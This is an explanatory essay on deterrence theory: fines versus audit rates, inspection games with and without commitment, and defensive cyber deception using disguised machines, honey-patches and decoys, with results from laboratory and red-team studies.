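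This is Becker's argument again, and it depends on how the agency benefits from an audit. The agency collects the penalty, so fewer audits with larger penalties bring in the same money. The hospital instead benefits from catching the employee, whatever he pays, and if it halved its audits, it would catch him half as often. So a larger common fine could hurt the hospital when it wanted the employee to attack the record it audited most, even if the fine cost nothing.

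### What keeps fines below the maximum

The result about higher penalties also assumes that penalties are free, that everyone can pay them and that audits never make mistakes.

Ability to pay is the most obvious limit on fines. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) shows that when people differ in wealth, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below the wealth of most people. A larger fine has no effect on people who already stand to lose everything they have, so if the authority raised the fine and cut detection, it would deter them less.

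Mistakes weaken deterrence from both sides. Let A be the chance that the authority clears a guilty person it has investigated, and C the chance that it punishes an innocent one. Someone then offends if his gain is more than

(1 − A − C)pf.

Fining the innocent weakens deterrence as much as clearing the guilty, because it reduces what a person gains by obeying the rule. If each error occurs 10% of the time, deterrence falls by a fifth. Raising the fine by a quarter would restore it, but innocent people would sometimes pay the larger fine too. Polinsky and Shavell point out in their survey that such errors discourage people from useful activities. For example, a nurse who fears a wrongful fine might avoid opening a record she needs.

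They also show that if offenders dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum. This argument counts the offender's discomfort as a loss to society, so it is weaker for a security agency. Becker notes that a rare large punishment deters people who dislike risk more than a frequent small one with the same average. A defender facing an enemy would welcome the extra deterrence, but a hospital has reasons to care about the strain this risk puts on its staff.

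A society may also object to punishing people very unequally for the same offense. Becker measures this inequality by the standard deviation of the punishment divided by its average, which equals √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 when the authority convicts 10% of offenders and almost 10 when it convicts 1%. If society counts this inequality as a loss, the best probability of conviction need not be close to zero.

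Marginal deterrence is another reason for restraint, because it usually requires lower fines for lesser offences. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that a higher chance of detection for the worst acts can serve the same purpose. The hospital in an audit game has a single fine, but it can still discourage the worst violations by auditing the most sensitive records more often.

### Models in which harsher penalties backfire

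In all of these arguments, a larger fine deters people more if everything else stays the same, but it may also change how its enforcers behave. Becker mentions that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. If doubling a fine of $1,000 lowers the chance of conviction from 50% to 20%, the expected fine falls from $500 to $400. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) cites a 1991 model by Andreoni with this effect, and a 2005 model by Kugler, Verdier and Zenou in which higher fines lead to more corruption.

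Buechel and Muehlheusser model an authority that delegates monitoring to an inspector and sees only how many offenders he catches. The number can be low because he is strict and few people offend, or because he is lax and misses most offenders. Since strict monitoring takes more effort, he always chooses the laxer way of producing a given number. The authority therefore cannot get him to monitor beyond the level that produces the most detections, however much it pays him. A larger fine deters more people at any given level of monitoring, but it also reduces how much monitoring the authority can get. They conclude that the second effect can be stronger, in which case more severe expected punishment leads to more offences.

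A simple case suggests that this outcome may be unusual if only the fine changes. Suppose people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between zero and $1,000. With a fine of $500, detections are highest when the inspector catches every offender, and half the population offends. With a fine of $1,000, detections are highest when the inspector catches half the offenders, and half the population still offends. In the basic model, once the fine is large enough, the lower catch rate offsets any further increase in the fine for any fixed distribution of gains, so the number of offences stays the same. For offences to increase, something else must also change, such as the distribution of gains.

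The problem could easily arise in a hospital whose managers audit their own staff. If the hospital judges the managers by the number of violations they report, a larger fine may only lead them to audit less.

### Severity and certainty

In Becker's argument, offenders respond equally to a 10% rise in the fine and a 10% rise in the chance of conviction. He reports that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more. Two 1960s studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, supported this view. Both used data on seven felonies in US states and found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, with the likelihood of conviction usually having the larger effect.

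Becker concludes that offenders, on balance, like risk. If so, detecting fewer offenses but punishing them more severely increases crime even when the average punishment stays the same, and the best policy combines a moderate punishment with a real chance of conviction.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because of how researchers measured the chance of conviction. Becker describes it as the number of convictions divided by the number of offences, and admits that the figures contain large errors. If a state records too many offences, its crime rate looks too high and its conviction rate too low, which creates an apparent link between the two even if none exists. The length of prison terms is not linked to the crime rate in this way, so comparing the effects of certainty and severity probably favours certainty. Crinò and colleagues' later work on prison inmates suggests that offenders respond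 to how steeply sanctions rise, but it does not settle whether severity or certainty matters more. Buechel and Muehlheusser note that researchers have struggled to find robust evidence for Becker's theory of deterrence.

An inspector should therefore check how much her plan depends on the fine having its full effect. In the two-record example, the best fine is 0.41 if the employee gives the fine its full weight. If he treats it as 80% of its real size, the best fine is 0.33, and if he treats it as half or less, the hospital should not set one. If the hospital set the fine at 0.41 and planned its audits assuming he gave it full weight, an employee who gave it half its weight would choose record 1 instead of record 2, as the hospital expected.

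## What payoff changes do when the defender cannot commit

The hospital in an audit game can plan its audits around the fine because the employee knows how often it checks each record. Other defenders cannot commit in this way. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of undercover officers, whom an attacker cannot usefully watch before he moves. An inspector may also announce a rate that nobody believes. In both cases the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium. Some payoff changes that help a committed defender do not help a defender in this position.

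### The inspection game

In the simplest case, one inspectee decides whether to break a rule while one inspector decides whether to check. In this table, the inspectee's payoff comes first.

| | She inspects | She does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| He violates | −4, −1 | 1, −5 |
| He complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker gains 1 from a violation if the defender does not inspect. If she does, he loses that gain and pays a fine of 4. Inspecting lowers the defender's payoff by 1, but catching a violation saves her the 5 she would lose by missing it.

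No pair of fixed choices is stable. If he always violates, she always inspects, so he complies, so she stops inspecting, so he violates again. Both therefore have to randomise, and a player randomises only when both options are equally good. If she inspects with probability c, a violation is worth

(1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c

to him, and compliance is worth zero, so c must be 0.2. If he violates with probability v, inspecting costs her 1 and not inspecting costs her 5v, so v must also be 0.2.

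If the fine rises to 9, a violation is worth 1 − 10c to him, and the inspection rate halves to 0.1. But the fine is not in the inspector's payoffs, so violations stay at 0.2, the rate that leaves her indifferent. The political scientist George Tsebelis published this argument in 1989 to challenge Becker, who had treated the chance of detection as something the authority sets rather than the result of an inspector's own calculation.

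Neither player is better off after the change. The inspector saves 0.1 on inspections but loses 0.1 by missing more violations. The inspectee's expected payoff is zero under either fine.

Violations in this game fall only if the inspector's payoffs change. If an inspection cost her 0.5 instead of 1, the other player would violate only 10% of the time, and she would inspect as often as before. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the general rule for a slightly different version, in which a caught offender keeps his gain. The crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from crime divided by the punishment.

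Tsebelis's result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for real agencies. The first is that the inspector does not keep the fine. If she did, a catch would be worth 5 plus the fine to her, and raising the fine from 4 to 9 would reduce violations from 11% to 7%. The second is that she can inspect as often as she likes. Suppose she has the staff to inspect only 15% of the time. With a fine of 4, that is too little to deter the attacker, so he always violates. With a fine of 9, an inspection rate of 10% is enough to make him indifferent, and violations drop to 20%. Raising the fine could therefore greatly reduce violations for an understaffed agency, even if it would have no effect for a well-staffed one.

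### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspector does much better if she can commit. Suppose she announces that she will inspect just over 20% of the time, and the inspectee believes her. A violation now has a negative expected payoff, so he complies. Her expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.2, all of it from carrying out inspections. With a fine of 9, she needs to inspect only a little over 10% of the time, and her loss falls to about 0.1. The larger fine, which did not help her when she could not commit, now halves her loss.

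Michael Maschler described this effect, known as inspector leadership, in 1966 for arms-control inspections. The inspection rate is essentially the same as in the Nash equilibrium, and only the inspectee's reply differs. Once he complies, every inspection wastes the inspector's money, so she would like to skip it, but he has to be sure that she won't. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) imagines her using a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds the inspectee can verify.

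Von Stengel extends the idea to a game in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over time and the inspectee sees each one. His motivating case is a state that diverts nuclear material in several steps. The smallest version has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. Suppose the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if the violation succeeds. If it is caught, the inspectee incurs a penalty of 4 and the inspector loses 0.5.

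Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.67. Neither figure depends on the penalty. With commitment, she inspects in the first period with probability 1/6, and he complies. If she inspects, she has no inspection left, so he violates in the second period. Otherwise, the remaining inspection deters him. Her expected loss is therefore 1/6, or 0.17, and a penalty of 9 would reduce it to 1/11, or 0.09. Von Stengel proves that with commitment, for any number of periods, inspections and violations, the inspectee complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out.

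An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate will stop violations only if she wants them to stop. Suppose she earns 5 for every catch, pays 1 for every inspection and loses nothing when a violation succeeds. If she commits to a rate that deters the inspectee, she pays for inspections and catches nobody. If she commits to a rate just below 20%, he always violates, and she profits by almost 0.8. So an agency that pays its inspectors by the catch should not also let them choose the rate they announce.

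### The two-target example

A patrol differs from an inspection because the guard is on duty anyway, and the defender decides only where to send him. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy whenever a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect just some of them. In the two-target example, the guard therefore spends 62.5% of the time at target 1 and 37.5% at target 2 with or without commitment, and the attacker expects 1.75 from attacking either target.

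What changes is the attacker's reply. Under commitment he always strikes target 2. If he did that when she had made no commitment, she would move the guard to target 2 all the time, and he would switch to target 1. He has to mix, and the mix must leave her indifferent about where the guard stands. A guard is worth 12 to her if the attack falls on target 1 (the difference between −10 and 2) and 5 if it falls on target 2. The attacker therefore strikes target 1 with probability 5/17 and target 2 with probability 12/17. With the guard at target 1, the defender's payoff is

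(5/17) × 2 + (12/17) × (−3) = −26/17,

or about −1.53, and with the guard at target 2 it is the same. Being unable to commit costs her about 0.40.

This calculation does not use the attacker's payoffs. If the defender adds a fine of 2 at target 1, the guard spends more time at target 2, as under commitment. Her payoff from an attack on target 2 rises from −1.125 to −0.78, and her payoff from an attack on target 1 falls from −2.5 to −3.33. Weighted by the attacker's probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 0.245, so they cancel. They also cancel for bait, a reward cut or any other change to the attacker's payoffs, as long as the attacker still attacks both targets with some probability.

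| Change | Defender's payoff with commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.125 | −1.53 |
| Fine of 2 at target 1 | −0.78 | −1.53 |
| Reward at target 1 cut by 2 | −0.86 | −1.53 |
| An extra 0.11 of a guard | −0.78 | −1.14 |
| Defender's own loss at target 1 cut from 10 to 8 | −1.125 | −1.33 |

The last two rows show that without commitment, the fine is worth nothing to the defender, though it was worth as much to her as 0.11 of an extra guard under commitment. The guard time is still worth 0.39. A defender who is unsure whether anyone can observe her patrols should therefore prefer to spend money on guards.

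By contrast, reducing the defender's own loss at target 1 helps her only when she cannot commit. The attacker never strikes there if she commits, but he does nearly a third of the time if she cannot. She then has a reason to move valuables away from the target instead of merely making it look less valuable.

The fine also raises what the ability to commit is worth to the defender, from 0.40 to 0.75. An agency that has changed its fines therefore has more reason to publish its patrol rates and prove that it keeps to them.

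### Changing which targets are in play

The cancellation holds only while the attacker mixes over the same targets. A payoff change can help an uncommitted defender by removing a target from that mix or by giving the attacker a reason not to attack.

Suppose the attacker in the two-target example can stay at home, which gives both sides a payoff of zero. Fines totalling slightly more than 7.3 are enough to deter him completely, whether or not the defender can commit. Without commitment, they raise the defender's payoff from −1.53 to zero. A smaller total would still help a committed defender, but not one who cannot commit.

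The defender can reach the same result with a smaller change in payoffs, about 3.5 units instead of 7.3, by cutting the reward at target 2 from 4 to just under 0.5. The guard can then spend about 80% of the time at target 1 and the rest at target 2, and neither target is worth attacking. An uncommitted defender does better to make target 2 less attractive so that she can concentrate on target 1, whereas a committed defender who wants to steer the attack makes target 2 more attractive.

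Fines can stop attacks in this game, although they could never stop violations in the inspection game. There, an inspector who expects no violations saves money by not inspecting, and violations return. A guard costs the same wherever he stands, so a defender who expects no attack neither gains nor loses by moving him. Only habit keeps his time correctly divided between the targets, and if he spent more of it at one, the other would become worth attacking again.

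Fixed schedules create another exception. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with four targets in which one guard must protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 and 4. A committed defender leaves the first pair unguarded half the time, which draws him to target 1 and gives her a payoff of 9.5. Without commitment, she has no reason to guard targets he never attacks, so the guard stays with the first pair. The attacker then strikes target 2, because it gives him 3 while target 1 gives him 2, and the defender gets −2.

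Here, if the defender imposed a fine that cut the attacker's payoff for being caught at target 2 by slightly more than 1, the attacker would prefer target 1 and the defender's payoff would rise from −2 to 10. Neither player randomises in this equilibrium, so no shift in their probabilities offsets the fine.

With more targets, it can be hard to tell which will drop out. Clanin and Bhattacharya give an example with six targets, three guards and an attacker who strikes two targets at once. An attack on a guarded target gives both sides nothing. The defender can set the attacker's reward at each target to one of two values.

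| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss if unguarded | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Attacker's reward, low setting | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Attacker's reward, high setting | 7 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The defender's payoff is −3.45 whether she sets all six rewards low or all high, even though the guards divide their time quite differently. The attacker always strikes target 6, which she never guards because it matters so little to her. He spreads his other attack over the remaining five targets so that she is indifferent about which of them to guard. Her losses alone therefore determine his probabilities, as in the two-target example.

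The defender's best payoff is −2.62, which she can reach by setting the reward low at target 1 and high at the others. An unguarded target 1 is then worth 1 to the attacker, while he can expect 1.36 from any of targets 2 to 5 even with the guards there. He therefore ignores target 1, and the three guards have to protect four targets instead of five. Raising the reward at just one of targets 2 to 5 and leaving the rest low is also enough, because target 1 is barely worth attacking when all the rewards are low. She would get −2.39 if the attacker ignored target 2, where she has the most to lose, but she cannot set its reward low enough for that.

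Clanin and Bhattacharya found this optimum by trying every combination, which is feasible with six targets but not with sixty. For the case without commitment, they give an algorithm whose running time depends on the size of the numbers in the game. The algorithm requires that the permitted rewards of different targets do not overlap. Their own example breaks this condition, because the range from 1 to 7 at target 1 contains both settings for target 2.

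The problem is harder if the defender can commit and the attacker strikes several targets. The proof that it is weakly NP-hard adapts the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The difficulty comes from the patrol, because finding the best commitment against several attacks is already weakly NP-hard when the payoffs are fixed. With several attacks, the best commitment also need not be a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can no longer rely on the same patrol with and without commitment.

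For a single attack, a method that finds the best payoffs under commitment may not find the best ones without it. Clanin and Bhattacharya infer that it does, on the grounds that the two equilibria coincide. In the two-target example, the coverage is the same in both, but the attacker's reply and the defender's payoff differ. Using a method built for commitment would lead to bait or a fine that gives a defender who cannot commit a payoff of −1.53.

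### Laboratory tests

Field studies give conflicting results on whether harsher punishment reduces crime, and they can rarely separate the offender's response from the inspector's. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Heiko Rauhut (2009) tested Tsebelis's prediction directly with 196 people in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. He divided them into inspectees, who could steal from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to check on the inspectees.

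Subjects first earned money in a quiz, so that thieves took something their victims had worked for. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly grouped two inspectees with two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in the 15 low-punishment rounds and 25 in the 15 high-punishment rounds. Half of the ten sessions began with the low punishment and half with the high one.

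In equilibrium, half of the inspectees should steal under either punishment. The table compares the predictions with the ranges that Rauhut and Junker report for the middle half of the rounds, combining the two orders.

| | Thefts, predicted | Thefts, observed | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low punishment | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| High punishment | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

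Inspectors inspected less when punishment was high, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Rauhut (2006) estimates in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* that high punishment lowered the inspection rate by 15 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63. It also lowered the theft rate by 21 points, although the theory predicts no change.

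These two departures are connected, because the thieves' behaviour shifted towards what earned them more points at the actual inspection rates. Under high punishment, inspectors checked perhaps 45% of the time, more than twice as often as they should have, and at that rate a theft loses the thief about 6 points on average. Under low punishment they checked too seldom, and a theft gained him nearly 2. Many thieves still stole when they could expect to lose points. Being slow to cut inspections therefore has some of the same effect as committing not to cut them.

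It is less clear how long this would last. Rauhut compared the results with a learning model in which players respond to their opponents' past choices, and concluded that people learn slowly in this game. Fifteen rounds may have been too few for inspectors to discover that they could save money. A professional inspectorate with years of records and a tight budget could behave more as the theory predicts.

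Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the pattern by simulating players who partly decide at random. Without randomness, the simulated players reproduced the equilibrium on average, but with large swings in crime and inspection from round to round. The simulations fitted the laboratory results best when chance had about half the weight in each decision. They conclude from this that punishment deters crime only because people are imperfectly rational.

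The simulation is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because Rauhut and Junker chose the amount and form of the randomness to see what would match the data, and other kinds of error might match too. More randomness also does not always make punishment more effective. In the version that fits the data, players who decide entirely at random steal half the time whatever the punishment. Risk aversion among thieves, a common alternative explanation, does fail, because a rational inspector would need fewer inspections to keep risk-averse thieves indifferent, and the theft rate would still not depend on the punishment.

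The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for a catch reduces crime but does not increase inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects in a similar game. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', whereas in a mixed equilibrium each player's behavior should depend only on the opponent's incentives.

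When the defender cannot commit, fines probably deter some offenders in practice, even where they would deter none in equilibrium. But the experiment does not support the idea that a larger fine lets her cut inspections without weakening deterrence, because the deterrence came from inspectors who kept inspecting.

An authority could also reward people for complying. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them if the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus. Suppose the inspector in the game above must pay a bonus of 1 whenever she inspects someone who has complied. Inspecting becomes less attractive to her, so the violation rate that leaves her indifferent rises from 20% to 33%. If somebody else paid the bonus, violations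 would stay at 20%.

In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than the theory predicts. The perverse effect of bonuses is therefore a poor reason to reject them, although the result doesn't justify preferring them to fines.

The comparison changes when the same people meet repeatedly. Rauhut and Junker mention an objection that Bianco and others raised against Tsebelis in 1990, that an inspectee may make a deal with the inspector. In the one-off inspection game, the inspectee's expected payoff is zero whether he complies or not, so he would want something in return. An employer who sees the same worker every day can offer him something.

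*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) studied this case and found that sanctions and rewards were equally effective at reducing shirking and raising joint earnings when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting first, rewards worked better. Employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. A hospital dealing with its own staff might be able to use this result, but an airport facing an attacker it will meet only once could not.

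### What an offender infers from the fine

These predictions also depend on what the offender believes about inspections. A legislature publishes its fines, but the inspection rate is usually harder to observe, so an offender may have to infer it from the fine. If he reasons as the Nash equilibrium requires, he expects a larger fine to mean fewer inspections. In the inspection game, he sees a fine of 9, concludes that the inspection rate has fallen to 10%, and violates as often as before.

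He may not reason that way. If he sees the fine rise from 4 to 9 and still expects an inspection 20% of the time, he expects a payoff of −1 from a violation, so he complies. He might even take the larger fine as a sign that the authority has become stricter and will inspect more. Either way, the fine deters him until he learns the true rate. An inspector who exploits his mistake by cutting inspections also gives him more chances to discover it, since each unpunished violation is evidence that she rarely checks.

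## Changing what the attacker believes a target is worth

A defender can deliberately mislead an attacker by making a target look more or less valuable than it is. This changes the target's perceived payoff (what the attacker believes it is worth) but not its true worth. Shi and colleagues treat a false appearance like any other change in payoffs, which is right as long as the attacker believes it.

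In the two-target example, bait of 2 at target 2 raised the defender's payoff from −1.125 to −0.78. Suppose the bait is fake, so that target 2 looks worth 6 to the attacker but is still worth 4. If he believes what he sees, she gets −0.78 without giving him any real bait. If he knows the truth, he expects 2.44 from target 1 and only 1.33 from target 2. He attacks target 1, which she now guards less of the time, and she gets −3.33. The fake bait therefore helps her only if the chance that he sees through it is below about 14%.

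Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception*, call an attacker naive if he is unaware that deception may be part of the game, and sophisticated if he is aware of it. Much of the work on planning for both kinds of attacker is about computer networks, where an intruder learns about the network largely by scanning it and the defender can control the scan results.

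### Disguised machines

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) models this situation as a cyber deception game. Each machine has a true configuration, such as its operating system and the services it runs, which determines how much an attacker gains by breaking into it. It also has a displayed configuration, which is all a scan reveals. The defender chooses the displayed configurations. She has no guards to place, and she loses whatever the attacker gains.

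Some disguises are impossible, and the defender must pay for each of the others from a fixed design budget. She also can't randomise over disguises as she would over patrols. Administrators seldom reconfigure a network, so the attacker has plenty of time to study the same disguises.

The attacker cannot tell apart two machines with the same display. He therefore chooses a display and attacks one of the machines behind it at random. If n(f, g) machines with true configuration f show display g, and U(f) is the value of that configuration to him, his expected payoff from display g is

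Σ n(f, g)U(f) / Σ n(f, g),

with both sums running over f. This is just the average true value of the machines behind the display.

Schlenker and colleagues consider two attackers. The informed one, whom they call powerful, knows how many machines of each kind are behind every display, but not which machine is which. He attacks the display whose machines have the highest average value. The naive one has a fixed ranking of displays, perhaps taken from a public database of software vulnerabilities, and attacks the highest-ranked display he can find. The defender knows this ranking.

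The defender has three machines, worth 10, 4 and 1. She can make any of them look like any other, and the naive attacker assumes that each machine is what it looks like. The table gives the defender's expected loss.

| Disguise | Informed attacker | Naive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| The 10 looks like the 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| All three look like the 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The 1 looks like the 10, and the 10 looks like the 4 | 7 | 1 |

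If all three machines look alike, either attacker gets the average value, 5. No disguise can hold an informed attacker below that. Schlenker and colleagues point out that a disguise only sorts the machines into groups, and the groups' averages can't all be below the overall average. More simply, the attacker can ignore the displays and pick a machine at random, which gives him 5 on average whatever the defender has done.

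A naive attacker trusts the displays, so he can do much worse than that. In the last row he attacks the machine worth 1. But an informed attacker facing the same disguise avoids that machine and chooses between the other two, for an average of 7. The defender should therefore use the misleading disguise only if she expects more than a third of her attackers to be naive.

If the defender can change only one machine's appearance, her best choice against an informed attacker is to make the machine worth 10 look like the one worth 1. The two are then worth 5.5 on average. She would face the same limit if the machines worth 10 and 4 ran software so different that she couldn't make them look alike.

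### Finding the best disguise

If one display fits every machine and the budget covers it, the defender can use it everywhere. Otherwise, Schlenker and colleagues prove that finding the best disguise against an informed attacker is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 5 and 8 becomes three machines with those values, plus two machines worth −8 each because they waste an attacker's effort or feed him false data. There are two displays. The three positive machines can show either, but one −8 machine can show only the first and the other only the second. The overall average is zero, and the defender can hold the attacker to zero only by putting the 8 behind one display and the 3 and the 5 behind the other. No efficient general method is known for finding such a split in a long list.

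A naive attacker is easier to plan for if the defender has no budget limit. She supposes that he will attack a particular display and rules out every display he ranks higher. Machines with no lower-ranked option have to show that display. She then assigns other machines to it, starting with the least valuable, as long as each one lowers the average value of the machines showing it. After trying this for every display, she keeps the best result. With a budget, the problem becomes NP-hard again, because deciding which valuable machines are worth the expense of hiding is a version of the knapsack problem.

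To find exact solutions against an informed attacker, Schlenker and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of machine and display. They replace the products of these variables and the attacker's payoff with the same kind of linear bounds that Shi and colleagues use for payoffs in round amounts.

They also propose a greedy method that goes through the machines in random order and gives each the display that keeps the attacker's best average payoff lowest across the machines assigned so far. It always leaves enough money to disguise the rest. A bad order can produce a very poor plan, so the method tries many orders and keeps the best plan.

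In simulations with 15 machines and 10 to 20 displays, the greedy method with 1,000 random orders finished in under a second, while the exact program slowed sharply as the number of displays grew. The attacker gained between 1.76% and 3.40% more under the greedy plans than under the best plans. With 10 machines and up to 10 displays, the greedy method found the optimum in 142 of 150 games. With 20 machines, it found the optimum in 96 of 150. In the 30 of those games with 10 displays, it found the optimum only 9 times, but its average loss was just 3.18%.

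Schlenker and colleagues also tested each plan against the type of attacker it wasn't made for. Plans made for a naive attacker did significantly worse than robust plans against an informed attacker, except in the smallest networks. Robust plans gave up most of what the defender could have gained against a naive attacker. The same trade-off appears in the three-machine example. Their game doesn't include an attacker with partial knowledge, though they accept that real attackers lie between the two extremes.

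### Attackers with other interests

The advice to make everything look alike depends on the two sides' interests being exactly opposed. *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its example is an attacker who wants money and a defender who cares most about national security. Later work calls these models cyber camouflage games.

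Suppose the defender would lose 10, 4 or 1 from a break-in at the three machines, but a thief values them at 3, 4 and 6. If she disguises nothing, he attacks the third, which he values most, and she loses 1. If she makes all three look alike, which was the best disguise before, she loses 5 on average.

However, the defender may not know which attacker she faces. For this case, Thakoor and colleagues suggest minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much more she loses than she would have with the best plan for the attacker who actually came. In the example, the attacker could be either the thief or a spy who values the machines as the defender does.

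| Machines that look alike | Loss to thief | Loss to spy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 and 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A defender who wanted to limit her worst loss would still make all three look alike. Minimax regret instead leaves the machine worth 1 visible, so that the thief can find it, and hides the other two behind a common display. That seems the more sensible plan unless she has good reason to expect a spy. (An attacker who knows that she is guessing may also try to mislead her about his interests.)

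Thakoor and colleagues also assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender. They reject the usual assumption that ties break in her favour, because she has to choose one fixed disguise and can't make the small adjustments that would produce that result. The resulting solution, called a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, may not exist in a game with patrols, but it always exists here because the number of possible disguises is finite.

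All these models assume that an attack on a machine succeeds. In practice the attacker needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of a particular weakness, and a disguise may lead him to use the wrong one. In *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues include this risk by having the attacker choose both a display and an exploit. If machines worth 10, 4 and 1 look alike and each needs a different exploit, his best choice is the exploit for the machine worth 10. It works one time in three, so he expects to gain 3.33, instead of the 5 he would expect if every attack succeeded.

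This refinement also makes some of the computation easier. If any disguise is possible and free, the defender never needs more than two displays, and she can find the best plan in O(k⁴) time for k machines. The same problem is NP-hard when every attack succeeds. In simulations with 15 machines and risk-averse attackers, minimax regret cut the worst-case regret by up to 40% compared with planning for a perfectly rational attacker.

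### Tests on people

The simulations show how well an algorithm solves the defender's problem, but only experiments on people can show whether a disguise fools anyone. In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022), Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues paid 18 people with hacking skills $50 each to break into up to three programs. Each program held a "flag", a string of text that proved the break-in. The researchers randomly left each program undefended, put it behind Snort (a filter that looks for known attack code) or gave it a honey-patch. A honey-patch fixes the weakness but hides the fix, so an attacker who tries to exploit it ends up in an isolated copy of the system with a fake flag.

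| Defence | Attempts | Real flags | Fake flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Snort | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

None of the people who took a fake flag realised it was fake until the experimenters told them. One of them then escaped from the isolated copy.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that deception does better than ordinary patching or blocking. The flags don't support the comparison with patching, since no program in the experiment had an ordinary patch. A honey-patch is itself a patch, and an ordinary patch would presumably have kept the real flags safe too. Beyond that protection, the deception left 12 attackers thinking they had succeeded, and a defender could have kept watching them.

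Larger experiments have used decoys, which are fake machines placed among real ones. In terms of the cyber deception game, a decoy that looks like the real machines lowers the average that limits every disguise. Adding one worthless decoy to the three machines brings an informed attacker's expected payoff down from 5 to 3.75, and adding three brings it down to 2.5. A decoy that looks more vulnerable than the real machines works differently, as bait, and only on someone who trusts its appearance. (Placing decoys along the route of a multi-step attack is a further problem.)

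*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a small study in which decoys seem to have worked as bait. Three professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them, tried to break into a working research network. They didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on their part of the network but drew 83% of the exploits. When an exploit failed, the red teamers blamed their typing or tools.

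The follow-up, the Tularosa study, was a controlled experiment with over 130 red teamers. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, which varied whether decoys were present and whether participants were told about possible deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses data from 123 of the participants. Each participant worked alone for a day on a simulated network of 50 real machines, to which the experimenters added 50 decoys for two of the four groups. The decoys answered scans but could not be broken into. One group with decoys and one without read the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

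| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

(EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. The paper also gives an average of 1.4 reported exploits for the two decoy groups combined, which doesn't fit the separate figures, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

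The decoys clearly slowed people down. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, which would have warned a live defender early. But the decoys do not seem to have attracted attackers more than the real machines did. They made up half of the machines and received 52% of the commands that named a machine's address, about what random choice would produce, and only 35% of the network traffic. They probably helped mainly by doubling the number of places an attacker had to look.

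*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception carried out on the machines themselves. Participants who faced it were more confused and surprised. According to Ferguson-Walter's account, significantly fewer of them completed their task of stealing data, and those who did took longer. They also spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

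### What a warning does

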